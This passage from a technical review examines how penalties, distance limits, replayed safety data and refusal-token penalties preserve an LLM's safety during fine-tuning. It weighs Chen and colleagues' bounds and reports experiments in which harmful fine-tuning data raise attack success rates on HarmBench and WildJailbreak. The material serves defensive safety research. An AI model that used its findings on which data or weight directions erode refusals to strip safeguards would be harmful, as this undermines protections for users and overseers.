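The instability of constrained training is a more serious objection. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reported that researchers mostly avoided Lagrangian training for deep networks, partly because updating $\lambda$ could disrupt the training of the weights. By 2025, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien could describe the Lagrangian approach as a dominant method for constrained deep learning, but the difficulties remain. Each step estimates the safety loss from a small batch of examples, so $\lambda$ responds to random noise as well as to real violations. According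 to the steering-vector study, its method does not guarantee that the final result meets the limits exactly. A developer who uses the Lagrangian method therefore still has to measure the safety loss at the end of the run.

A model that meets a limit exactly on the training data may still violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that this is no reason to prefer penalties, because safety achieved with a penalty is no more certain to carry over. But it does make meeting a limit exactly less useful in practice, since a developer who holds the training safety loss at exactly 0.04 may find that it is much higher on prompts the model has never seen.

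## Mathematical bounds on the cost of each restriction

Before training, a developer would like to know how much safety a penalty or a distance limit will preserve and how much it will reduce capability. Chen and colleagues address this with four theorems, two for each of their constraints. The theorems identify quantities that should matter, such as how closely the proxy safety data resembles the original. But they give only upper bounds, so the true losses may be much smaller, and three of the four theorems need a correction before they hold.

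### What the theorems measure

The safety gap, $G_s$, is the model's safety loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss any model could reach on those data. This lowest loss is above zero whenever a prompt has several acceptable answers. Suppose the data pair one prompt with two equally common refusals. The best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693. A model that gives each a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.916, so its gap is 0.223. The capability gap, $G_f$, is the same difference for the task data. Neither gap measures how often the model gives harmful or incorrect answers.

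The theorems treat each dataset as a distribution of prompts combined with a distribution of answers to each prompt $x$:

| Data | Prompts | Answers to prompt $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety data | $D_s$ | $\mu_s(x)$ |
| Proxy safety data | $\hat D$ | $\hat\mu(x)$ |
| Task data | $D_f$ | $\mu_f(x)$ |

### How much safety a penalty preserves

For the alignment loss constraint, Chen and colleagues analyse training with a fixed penalty on the proxy safety loss, so their results also cover the common practice of mixing safety examples into the task data. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) point out in *GR-SAP* that if safety examples make up a share $r$ of the mixture, the penalty coefficient is $\lambda = r/(1-r)$. With 10% safety examples, $\lambda$ is about 0.11.

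Theorem 1 bounds the safety gap. Chen and colleagues give only the general form, but their proof supplies the constants:

$$G_s \;\le\; \frac{2C}{\lambda} \;+\; 2C\,(d_{\text{prompts}} + d_{\text{answers}}) \;+\; \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_s \,\|\, \hat\mu).$$

$C$ is an upper limit on the loss for any single answer. The quantity $d_{\text{prompts}}$ is the sum of the absolute differences between each prompt's probability in the original data and in the proxy data. If the original data consist of two prompts in a 60:40 ratio and the proxy has them at 50:50, $d_{\text{prompts}}$ is 0.2. The quantity $d_{\text{answers}}$ is the same sum for the answers, averaged over the original prompts. The last term is the average KL divergence between the two sets of answers.

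The proof compares the trained model with an imitator that reproduces the proxy answers exactly. The imitator has the lowest proxy safety loss, but the trained model has the lowest weighted sum of task loss and proxy safety loss. So $\lambda$ times the trained model's extra safety loss on the proxy data can't exceed the amount by which its task loss is lower than the imitator's. That amount is at most $2C$, and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the first term. The other terms come from moving from the original data to the proxy and back.

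A larger $\lambda$ shrinks only the first term. If the proxy data differ from the original, the bound never falls below a floor, because a stronger penalty pulls the model closer to the wrong target. Fang and colleagues tested this on OLMo2, whose developers have published its training data. They fine-tuned it on five tasks with a 10% share of safety examples from various sources. The average share of harmful responses was 0.60% with the original safety data, 2.53% with the public dataset Aegis and 14.01% with BeaverTails, another public dataset. Without any safety data it was 0.95%, lower than with either public dataset.

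Fang and colleagues' own proxy, which they generated by prompting the model itself, did slightly better than the original data, at 0.50%. They had rewritten the model's unsafe answers as refusals, which a theory based on mismatch cannot count as an improvement. They also argue mathematically that their proxy is close to the original. The KL divergence between two datasets equals the divergence between their prompts plus the average divergence between their answers, and they consider both small. They base the first claim on the prompts' similar meanings, but the prompt divergence is infinite if the original data contain even one prompt that the proxy source could never produce. They base the second on the strong representational power of language models, which shows only that a model could match the original answers. The OLMo2 results are better evidence than this argument.

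### The size of the constant

Chen and colleagues' proof requires $-\log P(y \mid x) \le C$ for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$, where $P$ is the model's probability. This means that no permitted model gives any answer a probability below $e^{-C}$. The paper states this as its first assumption but omits the minus sign, printing $\log P(y \mid x) \le C$. Every model satisfies the printed version with $C = 0$, because a probability is never above 1 and so its logarithm is never above zero. The penalty term would then disappear from the bound.

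With this reading, $C$ is very large. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce $32{,}000^{20}$ different 20-token answers. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one answer has a probability of $32{,}000^{-20}$ or less. $C$ must therefore be at least $20 \times \ln 32{,}000 \approx 207$. With $\lambda = 1$, the first term alone is about 415, whereas the loss on an ordinary 20-token refusal might be 3 or 4. Counting only answers that occur in the data would reduce $C$, but $C$ would still have to cover the least likely of them. The form of the bound in Theorem 1 is therefore useful, but its value should not be expected to predict an actual safety loss.

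### The role of shared prompts

Theorem 2 bounds the capability gap without any such constant:

$$G_f \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x \text{ in both}} \hat D(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both the proxy safety data and the task data. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, 10% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and the divergence between the safety and task answers to each of these prompts is 2. The bound is then $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.1$. If the datasets share no prompts, or if the answers to the shared prompts are the same in both, the bound is zero.

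This proof also compares the trained model with an ideal one. The ideal model gives the task answers to every task prompt and the safety answers to every other prompt. It performs perfectly on the task and loses safety only on the shared prompts, by exactly the amount in the sum. The trained model's weighted sum of losses is no higher than the ideal model's, so its task loss can exceed the ideal model's by at most $\lambda$ times that amount.

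This comparison works only if the family of models contains the ideal model. Chen and colleagues assume that the family can produce the original safety answers, the proxy answers and the task answers, but not that one model can combine the last two, as the ideal model does. For example, a model might have a single weight $p$, between 0.1 and 0.9, which is its probability of refusing any prompt. The safety data contain only prompts about weapons, with refusals 90% of the time. The task data contain only maths problems, with refusals 10% of the time, say because some have no solution. Setting $p = 0.9$ reproduces the safety answers and $p = 0.1$ reproduces the task answers, so the assumption holds. The datasets share no prompts, so the theorem gives a capability gap of zero. But training with $\lambda = 1$ ends at $p = 0.5$, where the actual gap is 0.37.

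Theorem 2 therefore also requires that one model can behave in both ways at once. This is plausible for a large language model, since aligned models already solve maths problems and refuse to help with weapons, but less certain for a small LoRA update. Training must also find the model with the lowest weighted loss, and neither theorem addresses whether it does. Later theory has the same limitation. *Learning to Stay Safe* derives its results from simplified objectives and describes them as stylised, not as a full account of how large models train.

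With the stronger assumption, the safety bound improves too. Consider an ideal model that gives the safety answers to every safety prompt and the task answers to every other prompt. Repeating the proof of Theorem 1 with this model replaces the term $2C/\lambda$ with

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{x \text{ in both}} D_f(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_f(x) \,\|\, \hat\mu(x)\big).$$

This refinement follows from Chen and colleagues' argument, although they don't state it. If 10% of the task prompts also occur in the safety data and the divergence is 2, the term is 0.4 at $\lambda = 0.5$. If the datasets share no prompts, the term is zero for any positive $\lambda$. In this theory, the task conflicts with the proxy safety data only where the two datasets contain different answers to the same prompt. That fits Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after a short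 fine-tuning run on harmless data.

In the formulas, two datasets overlap only where they contain identical prompts. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I terminate a process?" are different prompts, so most pairs of real datasets have almost no overlap by this definition. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to datasets with similar kinds of prompt, which is reasonable but goes beyond what they prove.

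Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, measured the looser kind of overlap. They safety-trained two versions of a Llama-2 model, one on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later task data and the other on the 5,000 least similar, judged by the model's internal representations. The two versions were about equally safe before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the version trained on similar safety data gave harmful responses to 44.7% of prompts and the other to 39.7%. Adding a 3% share of safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered these rates to 27.7% and 17.3%.

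These results concern safety, which Theorem 2 does not cover, but they are mostly consistent with the refined safety bound. However, after fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the version with similar safety data was slightly safer, at 67.0% against 69.7%. With only 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca as the task, a random selection also did worse than either extreme.

### Why these bounds do not prove a trade-off

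As $\lambda$ rises, the safety bound falls and the capability bound rises. The actual capability gap can stay at zero while its upper bound rises, so these bounds don't prove a trade-off.

A stronger penalty can never worsen the proxy safety loss or improve the task loss, provided that training finds the true minimum each time. Suppose model A minimises the weighted sum for a small $\lambda$ and model B for a larger one. If B had the higher proxy safety loss, raising $\lambda$ would increase B's sum more than A's. A's sum was no higher than B's at the small $\lambda$, so B could not be the minimiser at the larger one. B's safety loss is therefore no higher than A's, and its task loss cannot be lower, because B would then have had the lower sum at the small $\lambda$. Both losses stay the same if a single model reaches the lowest possible value of each. Whether safety reduces task performance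 depends on whether such a model exists, which the theorems do not establish.

### A limit on how far the weights move

The alignment parameter constraint keeps the weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the aligned model $\theta_s$. Theorem 3 bounds the safety gap of the resulting model $\theta$:

$$G_s(\theta) \;\le\; G_s(\theta_s) + \ell\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\ell$ is the local sensitivity, the most the safety loss can change per unit of distance within the limit. If $\ell = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, fine-tuning can raise the safety loss by at most 0.15. Chen and colleagues assume that $\ell$ exists, and the bound follows directly from its definition.

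Theorem 4 concerns capability. Let $g$ be the length of the task loss's gradient at the aligned model, or in other words how steeply the task loss falls in the best direction. Let $M$ be the curvature constant, which limits how quickly that slope can flatten as the weights move. The theorem is

$$G_f(\theta) \;\le\; G_f(\theta_s) - \frac{g^2}{2M}.$$

The distance limit $\varepsilon$ does not appear in this bound, except through any effect it has on $M$. That can't be right, since a model with $\varepsilon$ close to zero can hardly move and so can hardly improve. The error is in the proof, which uses a single step of length $s$ in the steepest direction. Such a step lowers the task loss by at least $gs - \tfrac{1}{2}Ms^2$. This guarantee is largest at $s = g/M$, where it equals $g^2/2M$, but a step that long is permitted only if $\varepsilon \ge g/M$. Chen and colleagues require the step to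 stay within the limit, yet they use the gain from the full step even when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $g/M$.

For a smaller limit, the longest permitted step has length $\varepsilon$ and the guaranteed gain is

$$g\varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}M\varepsilon^2.$$

This correction is a derivation from the paper's proof and does not appear in the paper. With $g = 2$ and $M = 10$, the full gain of 0.2 requires a limit of at least 0.2. A limit of 0.05 guarantees only $0.1 - 0.0125 = 0.0875$. The table combines the corrected bound with Theorem 3, again with $\ell = 3$ (all values are invented):

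| Distance limit $\varepsilon$ | Guaranteed fall in task loss | Maximum rise in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0875 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Under the corrected bound, moving half the distance needed for the maximum guaranteed gain guarantees three quarters of that gain. The guarantee stops growing beyond a distance of 0.2, though the actual task loss may continue to fall.

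The same reasoning can give a minimum for how much task improvement a distance limit prevents. If $M$ also limits how quickly the slope can steepen, no move of length $\varepsilon$ or less can lower the task loss by more than $g\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}M\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best possible improvement is between 0.0875 and 0.1125. If unrestricted fine-tuning would lower the task loss by 0.5, the limit prevents at least 0.3875 of that improvement, whatever happens to safety. A limit on the safety loss has no such guaranteed minimum, since a model may be able to move a long way without becoming less safe.

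### How sensitive safety is to changes in the weights

Theorem 3 depends on $\ell$, which has to hold in every direction, including the worst. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that directions differ greatly. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B. From a sample of such perturbations, they concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of all directions leave the model's score on a safety benchmark unchanged. But even a small step in the most damaging direction they found destroyed safety and every other ability they tested.

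Ordinary fine-tuning falls between the worst direction and random directions. Safety deteriorated sooner along the direction of a run on Alpaca than in random directions, and training on harmful examples made safety collapse but left maths and coding intact. A bound with $\ell$ large enough for the worst direction is therefore very loose for most fine-tuning runs.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that benchmark scores stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, whereas measures based on the model's probabilities changed smoothly. The smooth change supports the assumption that the safety loss has a finite $\ell$. But a small rise in the safety loss may take the model past the point at which its refusals fail, and Theorem 3 does not determine where that point is.

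Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe the sensitivity more precisely, under the assumption that the aligned model already has the lowest possible safety loss. It then sits at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero, and the safety loss initially rises with the square of the distance:

$$\text{rise in safety loss} \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta.$$

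$\Delta$ is the change in the weights, and the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sharply the safety loss curves in each direction. If the largest curvature is 100, a move of 0.05 raises the safety loss by at most about 0.125, and a move half as long raises it by at most about 0.031. So $\ell$ shrinks as the distance limit tightens, and halving a small limit can reduce the worst-case damage by three quarters instead of half.

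Springer and colleagues also estimated $F$ and found that the curvature is concentrated in a few directions. If 100 directions out of 8 billion are sensitive, on average only about one part in 80 million of a random change's squared length lies along them. Random changes are therefore almost harmless, as the noise experiments also suggest. Fine-tuning causes more damage because its changes are not random.

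### Whether some cost is unavoidable

Proving that a trade-off is unavoidable requires a lower bound. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives an exact limit for a simplified case. He assumes that safety and a capability each correspond to a fixed direction in the model's activations, and that training can shift the activations by a total distance of at most $B$. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions and $\Delta_C$ is the change in capability, the largest possible safety gain is

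$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

For every $\Delta_C$ from $-B$ to $B$, some shift achieves this value, so the formula gives the exact trade-off curve, not just a bound.

Young writes about adding safety to a capable model, but the formula is symmetric, so it also applies to fine-tuning a safe one. If safety must stay fixed, the largest capability gain is $B\sin\alpha$. At 90 degrees this is the full $B$, so keeping safety fixed sacrifices no capability. The gain falls to $0.87B$ at 120 degrees, $0.5B$ at 150 degrees and zero at 180 degrees. The loss is therefore modest unless the two directions are strongly opposed.

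In Young's formula, an angle of zero gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together, although he describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off. The real conflict is at 180 degrees. His "tax rate", the square of $\cos\alpha$ for a single capability, is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. At 90 degrees, the two goals still compete for the limited distance, although he considers the trade-off to have vanished. A shift that achieves $0.8B$ of capability can achieve at most $0.6B$ of safety.

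The cost then depends on the angle in real models. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared the gradients for safety and for several tasks in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The safety gradients occupied only a few directions and often conflicted with the task gradients, meaning the angle between them was above 90 degrees. A single safety example was enough to estimate the main safety direction. Their method removes the conflicting part of each task update, so to a first approximation the update does not change the safety loss.

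Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even if it avoids the sensitive directions at the start. A task's gradient may initially have almost no component in those directions, but it turns as the weights move and can carry the model into them. For an effect of strength $\gamma$ and training time $t$, the curvature-weighted displacement in the sensitive directions is at least about $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$. The safety loss rises with the square of this displacement, which gives $\tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2 t^4$. Doubling the training time would then multiply the increase by 16. They offer this to explain why safety seems to fail suddenly, and they call the decline "structurally inevitable" under their conditions.

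The final step does not follow, because their formula for the safety loss has an error that can grow with the cube of the total distance moved, and early in training $t^3$ is much larger than $t^4$. In a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, this error can cancel the predicted damage entirely. Let the safety loss be $(a - b^2)^2$ and the task loss be $-b - 2ab + \tfrac{2}{3}b^3$, and start at $a = b = 0$. The only sensitive direction is $a$, and the task gradient initially has no component in it. Training then moves the weights along the path $a = t^2$, $b = t$. The displacement in the sensitive direction grows with $t^2$, as the theory requires, but $a - b^2$ stays at zero and the model loses no safety. Such cancellation would be a coincidence in a real network, so growth with the fourth power may still be typical, though it isn't inevitable.

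Springer and colleagues' experiments don't test the fourth power either. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed how far each change in the weights extended into the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, although it failed for one selection of Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. They did not measure $\gamma$, because doing so takes too much compute for models of this size. Their premise that the task gradient starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions is also hard to reconcile with the frequent conflicts that Zhang and colleagues found. Where the gradients conflict from the start, the damage begins immediately and grows with $t^2$.

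Another lower bound applies only to training on two goals in sequence. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) study a model that learns first from human preferences and then from ordinary examples, with no reminder of the preferences in the second stage. They prove that for some datasets the final model stays a fixed amount worse than the best compromise between the two goals, however long each stage lasts and however the developer weights the goals. The proof uses specially constructed data and a simplified model, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They also prove that training converges to the best compromise if it alternates between the goals at random, with probabilities that reflect the desired weights.

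## Experiments that vary the strength of a penalty

Experiments are needed to measure how much safety a model gains, and how much of the task it fails to learn, as the penalty coefficient λ rises, because upper bounds don't determine either amount. Chen and colleagues ran such experiments to test their theorems. Since then, other researchers have designed penalties that restrict something other than the average safety loss, and some have tested them at more than one strength.

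### Penalties on safety loss and on distance

Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated the result as their aligned model. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA at rank 16, which trains about 8.4 million parameters, or 0.12% of the model's total. The fine-tuning datasets were Alpaca, Commitpackft (requests to edit code) and Open-Platypus (reasoning problems). Each had 20,000 examples, and each run made three passes over the data.

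Chen and colleagues measured the safety gap as the rise in loss on Orca since alignment, and the capability gap as how far the task loss exceeded that of a model trained on the task without restriction. Both measures use training examples, so they don't show how the model would do on new prompts. The results are presented as plotted curves, which are clear enough to rank the options but not to measure the differences precisely.

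The first experiment varied λ with three sources of proxy safety data: Orca itself and two versions of Alpaca. The Alpaca versions share the same prompts, but one has answers by GPT-4 and the other has answers by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. At every λ above zero, the loss on Orca was lowest with Orca as the proxy, and lower with the GPT-4 version of Alpaca than with the text-davinci-003 version. Because the two Alpaca versions differ only in their answers, comparing them supports the claim that proxy answers should resemble the originals. But the penalty here preserved GPT-4's way of answering ordinary questions, so the experiment does not show whether the same holds for refusals.

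For the trade-off curves, the researchers used Orca as the safety data and set λ to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These values correspond to mixing safety examples into the task data at shares from 9% to 47%. On each task, a larger λ gave a lower loss on Orca and a higher task loss. The direction of these changes was almost certain in advance, because the researchers measured the loss on the same data that they penalised. The curves are informative because they show how much the task loss rose on each task.

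Commitpackft had the smallest capability gap. Chen and colleagues attribute this to low context overlap, since requests to edit code have little in common with Orca's general prompts, while Alpaca's prompts closely resemble Orca's. This explanation fits Theorem 2, but the datasets also differ in other ways. An edited file usually repeats most of the original, which is already in the prompt, so most of its tokens are easy to predict and fine-tuning has less loss to reduce. The gap also depends on answer length. A better test would keep the task fixed and change only the safety prompts.

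The last comparison was between the penalty on safety loss and a penalty on the squared distance from the aligned weights. The distance penalty could keep the loss on Orca low, but it left a larger capability gap, probably because it discourages movement in every direction equally. In the noise experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, most directions did no harm to safety, so much of this restriction has no safety benefit. The comparison may also favour the loss penalty. If it used Orca as the safety data, as the other trade-off curves did, only the loss penalty trained directly on the examples used to measure safety.

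Both methods were fixed penalties, so the result concerns what a method restricts, not how it enforces the restriction. It also comes from a single model that was three years old by 2026. A penalty on the weights can also treat some directions differently from others. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such penalty, called AsFT. It takes the difference between the weights of an aligned model and a misaligned one as a safety direction and penalises movement perpendicular to it. Suppose the safety direction is east and an update moves the weights three units east and four units north. A plain distance penalty counts the distance of five units, whereas AsFT counts only the four units north. How much freedom this adds depends on how much of the task's update lies along the safety direction.

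### Replaying the model's own answers

When the original safety data are unavailable, Fang and colleagues have the aligned model generate a proxy. Their method, GR-SAP, begins the model's reply for it with a phrase about a request that it refused, and the model completes the sentence by inventing the request. They repeat this 512 times for each of 38 topics, such as weapons and privacy violations, and remove duplicates and irrelevant requests. The model then answers what remains. A classifier called WildGuard checks the answers, and the model replaces each unsafe one with a refusal. With a share $r$ of these examples in the training data, the loss is

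$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{r}{1-r}\, L_{\text{replay}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the safety loss on the generated examples.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks with and without a 10% share of generated data. The table gives the share of harmful responses, averaged over the five tasks, and the accuracy on two of them. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which of two options fills a gap in a sentence.

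| Model | Harmful responses, $r = 0$ → 0.1 | GSM8K accuracy | WinoGrande accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.95% → 0.50% | 66.8% → 67.3% | 76.1% → 75.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.28% → 0.58% | 65.2% → 65.3% | 82.2% → 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.41% → 10.70% | 76.8% → 77.8% | 79.3% → 77.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.54% → 13.68% | 55.8% → 53.7% | 82.4% → 73.1% |

For the first three models, accuracy barely changes on maths and falls by less than two points on WinoGrande. Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande seems to fall much more, but its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so the true size of the drop is uncertain.

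Fang and colleagues also varied $r$ from 0 to 0.3 for OLMo2 and Llama-3, and found that adding more safety data did not always make the models safer. On WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests, Llama-3 gave harmful responses to about 23% of prompts after maths training without safety data. After training on GSM8K, this fell to 0.86% at $r = 0.1$ but rose to 8.07% towards $r = 0.3$. After training on MATH, a harder set of problems, it rose from 0.62% to 4.54%. They report only harm for this sweep, so it doesn't show how accuracy changed between the two ends of the range.

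The rebound is consistent with the rule that a stronger penalty never worsens the loss it applies to, because the harmful responses came from different prompts. Fang and colleagues suggest that a large amount of generated data adds noise that blurs the model's safety boundaries.

Another possibility is that the composition of the data changed along with its quantity. Rewritten refusals fill half of the safety share when there are enough of them, but unsafe answers usually make up less than 10% of what the model generates. A training set of 7,168 examples needs about 360 rewritten refusals at $r = 0.1$ and 1,075 at $r = 0.3$. If the supply ran out, the extra examples would all be answers the model already gave.

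GR-SAP's raw generated data barely reduced Llama-3's average share of harmful responses, from 6.28% without any safety data to 5.91%. Removing the unsafe answers from that data reduced the share to 4.99%, and rewriting them as refusals instead reduced it to 0.58%. So most of GR-SAP's benefit for this model comes from new safety training on difficult requests rather than from preserving what the model already did. WildGuard both selected the answers to rewrite and judged the final models, which may exaggerate the improvement.

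The content of the safety data can matter more than λ. BeaverTails, which made OLMo2 less safe, also made Llama-3 less safe. Mixing in 10% BeaverTails raised Llama-3's average rate of harmful responses to 31.60%, about five times the rate with no safety data. A developer who responded by raising λ would probably make the problem worse.

The sweep also changed the amount of task data, because the total number of training examples was constant and every added safety example replaced a task example. On GSM8K, going from $r = 0.1$ to $r = 0.3$ reduces the number of maths problems from about 6,450 to 5,020. Any drop in accuracy could therefore be due to the penalty, the loss of training data, or both.

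### Penalties on refusal words

Refusals use a small vocabulary, so a penalty can concentrate on a few tokens and leave the rest of the model's output free to change. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, do this with words such as "I" and "cannot". A language model first gives every token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Their method, safety token regularization, penalises changes in the logits of the chosen tokens:

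$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} \bigl(\ell_{t,k}(\theta) - \ell_{t,k}(\theta_s)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $\ell_{t,k}(\theta)$ is the logit that the model gives to safety token $k$ at position $t$ of a training example, and $\theta_s$ is the aligned model. The penalty uses the task examples, so it needs no safety data. It relies on the assumption that a model that keeps its logit for "cannot" in the middle of a recipe or a maths solution will also keep it after a harmful request.

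A token's probability can change even if its logit stays fixed. Suppose the only two candidates for the next token are "I", with a logit of 5, and "Sure", with a logit of 3. The model picks "I" about 88% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "Sure" to 9 and leaves the logit of "I" at 5, the penalty is zero, but the probability of "I" falls to about 2%.

The method nevertheless worked well in tests. Bach and Tran tried two strengths and two choices of token, and measured the loss on held-out examples of the task. They don't name the model or the dataset for this comparison.

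| Penalty | Attack success rate | Held-out task loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 16.7% | 0.79 |
| λ = 1, "I" | 2.9% | 0.80 |
| λ = 1, "cannot" | 3.1% | 0.80 |
| λ = 2, "I" | 0.58% | 0.81 |
| λ = 2, "cannot" | 1.9% | 0.81 |

The rise in task loss from 0.79 to 0.81 means that the typical probability of a correct token fell by about 2%, which is small compared with the improvement in safety. The attack success rate was still falling at the highest strength. However, Bach and Tran measured attack success by searching for keywords, and a penalty that preserves the word "cannot" makes a response more likely to contain one. Their other tests, which used a safety classifier, give more reliable support. After Llama-2 trained on 100 purely harmful examples, the classifier flagged 62.3% of its responses with plain LoRA and none with the penalty. For Llama-3-8B, it flagged 47.3% with plain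 LoRA, 13.5% with a penalty on "I" and 4.0% with a penalty on both "I" and "cannot".

Penalising randomly chosen tokens also made Llama-2 safer after training on Alpaca. Bach and Tran say they don't know why. The result suggests that some of the benefit comes from staying close to the aligned model in general, and only the rest from the meaning of the words.

To select safety tokens, Wang and colleagues take an aligned model's answers to harmful prompts and compare the probabilities that the aligned model and its base version give to every possible token at each position. They choose the 50 tokens whose probability increases most, on average, from the base model to the aligned one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and the comma.

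To check that the 50 safety tokens affect safety, Wang and colleagues raised the tokens' logits by 5 while the model was answering harmful prompts, and the attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same with random tokens raised the rate slightly, to 35.0%, and forbidding the safety tokens raised it to 41.5%. They conclude that safety depends strongly on these tokens, but the dependence seems weaker than that, since the model still avoided harmful answers to more than half of the prompts when it couldn't use any of them.

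Their method, PACT, adds a penalty on the difference in probabilities for the safety tokens:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in S} q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}.$$

$S$ is the set of safety tokens, and $p_t(v)$ is the fine-tuned model's probability for token $v$, considering only the tokens in $S$. $q_t(v)$ is the aligned model's probability for $v$ multiplied by the token's importance, which is its average increase in the earlier comparison, then rescaled so that the values add up to 1.

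Because the importance weights apply to $q_t$ but not $p_t$, the penalty is usually above zero even for the aligned model itself. Suppose there are two safety tokens, the aligned model gives them equal probability, and one is three times as important. Then $q_t$ is 0.75 and 0.25, $p_t$ is 0.5 and 0.5, and the penalty is 0.13. Training will therefore push even an undamaged model towards the words most typical of refusals. This may be why fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 9.5% to 0%.

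PACT also changes the reference the model has to match. If a training example contains a harmful answer, even the aligned model becomes less likely to refuse once it is given the request and the beginning of that answer. Wang and colleagues therefore mix the aligned model's scores with those it produces when given the answer so far without the request. They intend the second set to count mainly when the example is harmful. Their formula is less selective than that, because near the start of an answer the second set's share always lies between 27% and 73%, and it is 50% when there is no sign of harm.

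They added the components one at a time to test how much each contributes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, with harmful examples as 10% of the training data.

| Version of the penalty | HarmBench attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence over all tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Safety tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| With importance weights | 51.5% | 89.2% |
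| With the mixed reference | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| With less mixing later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens, which gives the method its name, lowered attack success by only four points, while the mixed reference lowered it by 41. Accuracy stayed within a point throughout, so this test doesn't support the idea that penalizing all tokens reduces capability much more than penalizing only safety tokens. It may at a higher penalty strength, or on a task that changes the model's output more than choosing one of a few topics does.

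Wang and colleagues also varied λ. As λ increased, attack success fell substantially while accuracy remained stable. However, as in the sweep of GR-SAP, the strongest setting was not the best one. Safety was best at λ = 3, and above 5 the penalty began to interfere with learning the task.

### Whether one strength suits every task

Wang and colleagues used λ = 3 in all their main experiments, so we can see what a single coefficient does under different conditions. Each run used 5,000 examples, and 500 of these were harmful in every row except the last. SST-2 is the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

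| Model and task | HarmBench attack success, no penalty → λ = 3 | Task accuracy, no penalty → λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 94.5% → 29.5% | 81.7% → 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 95.0% → 20.5% | 95.9% → 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 95.0% → 13.5% | 89.9% → 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.0% → 0.0% | 75.6% → 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 77.0% → 4.0% | 46.4% → 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 86.0% → 14.5% | 75.7% → 79.8% |
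| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News, no harmful data | 8.0% → 6.0% | 90.9% → 88.6% |

The coefficient always reduced attack success, but the final rate varied by model and task. A developer who needed a rate below 10% would have succeeded with the two Llama models but failed with Qwen and Gemma on the same task. The same Qwen model also reached a different level of safety on each of three tasks. The earlier example with $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-2)^2$ showed that a fixed penalty behaves this way even with a single weight, and the table suggests that the effect is large in real models.

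The last row shows a penalty that is too strict. Plain fine-tuning on clean news data left HarmBench attack success at 8.0%, close to the original model's 7.0%. Adding the penalty lowered attack success by only two points and reduced accuracy by 2.3 points, a larger loss of accuracy than when the harmful data was present. A 10% limit on attack success, for example, would have had no effect in this run because plain fine-tuning already met it.

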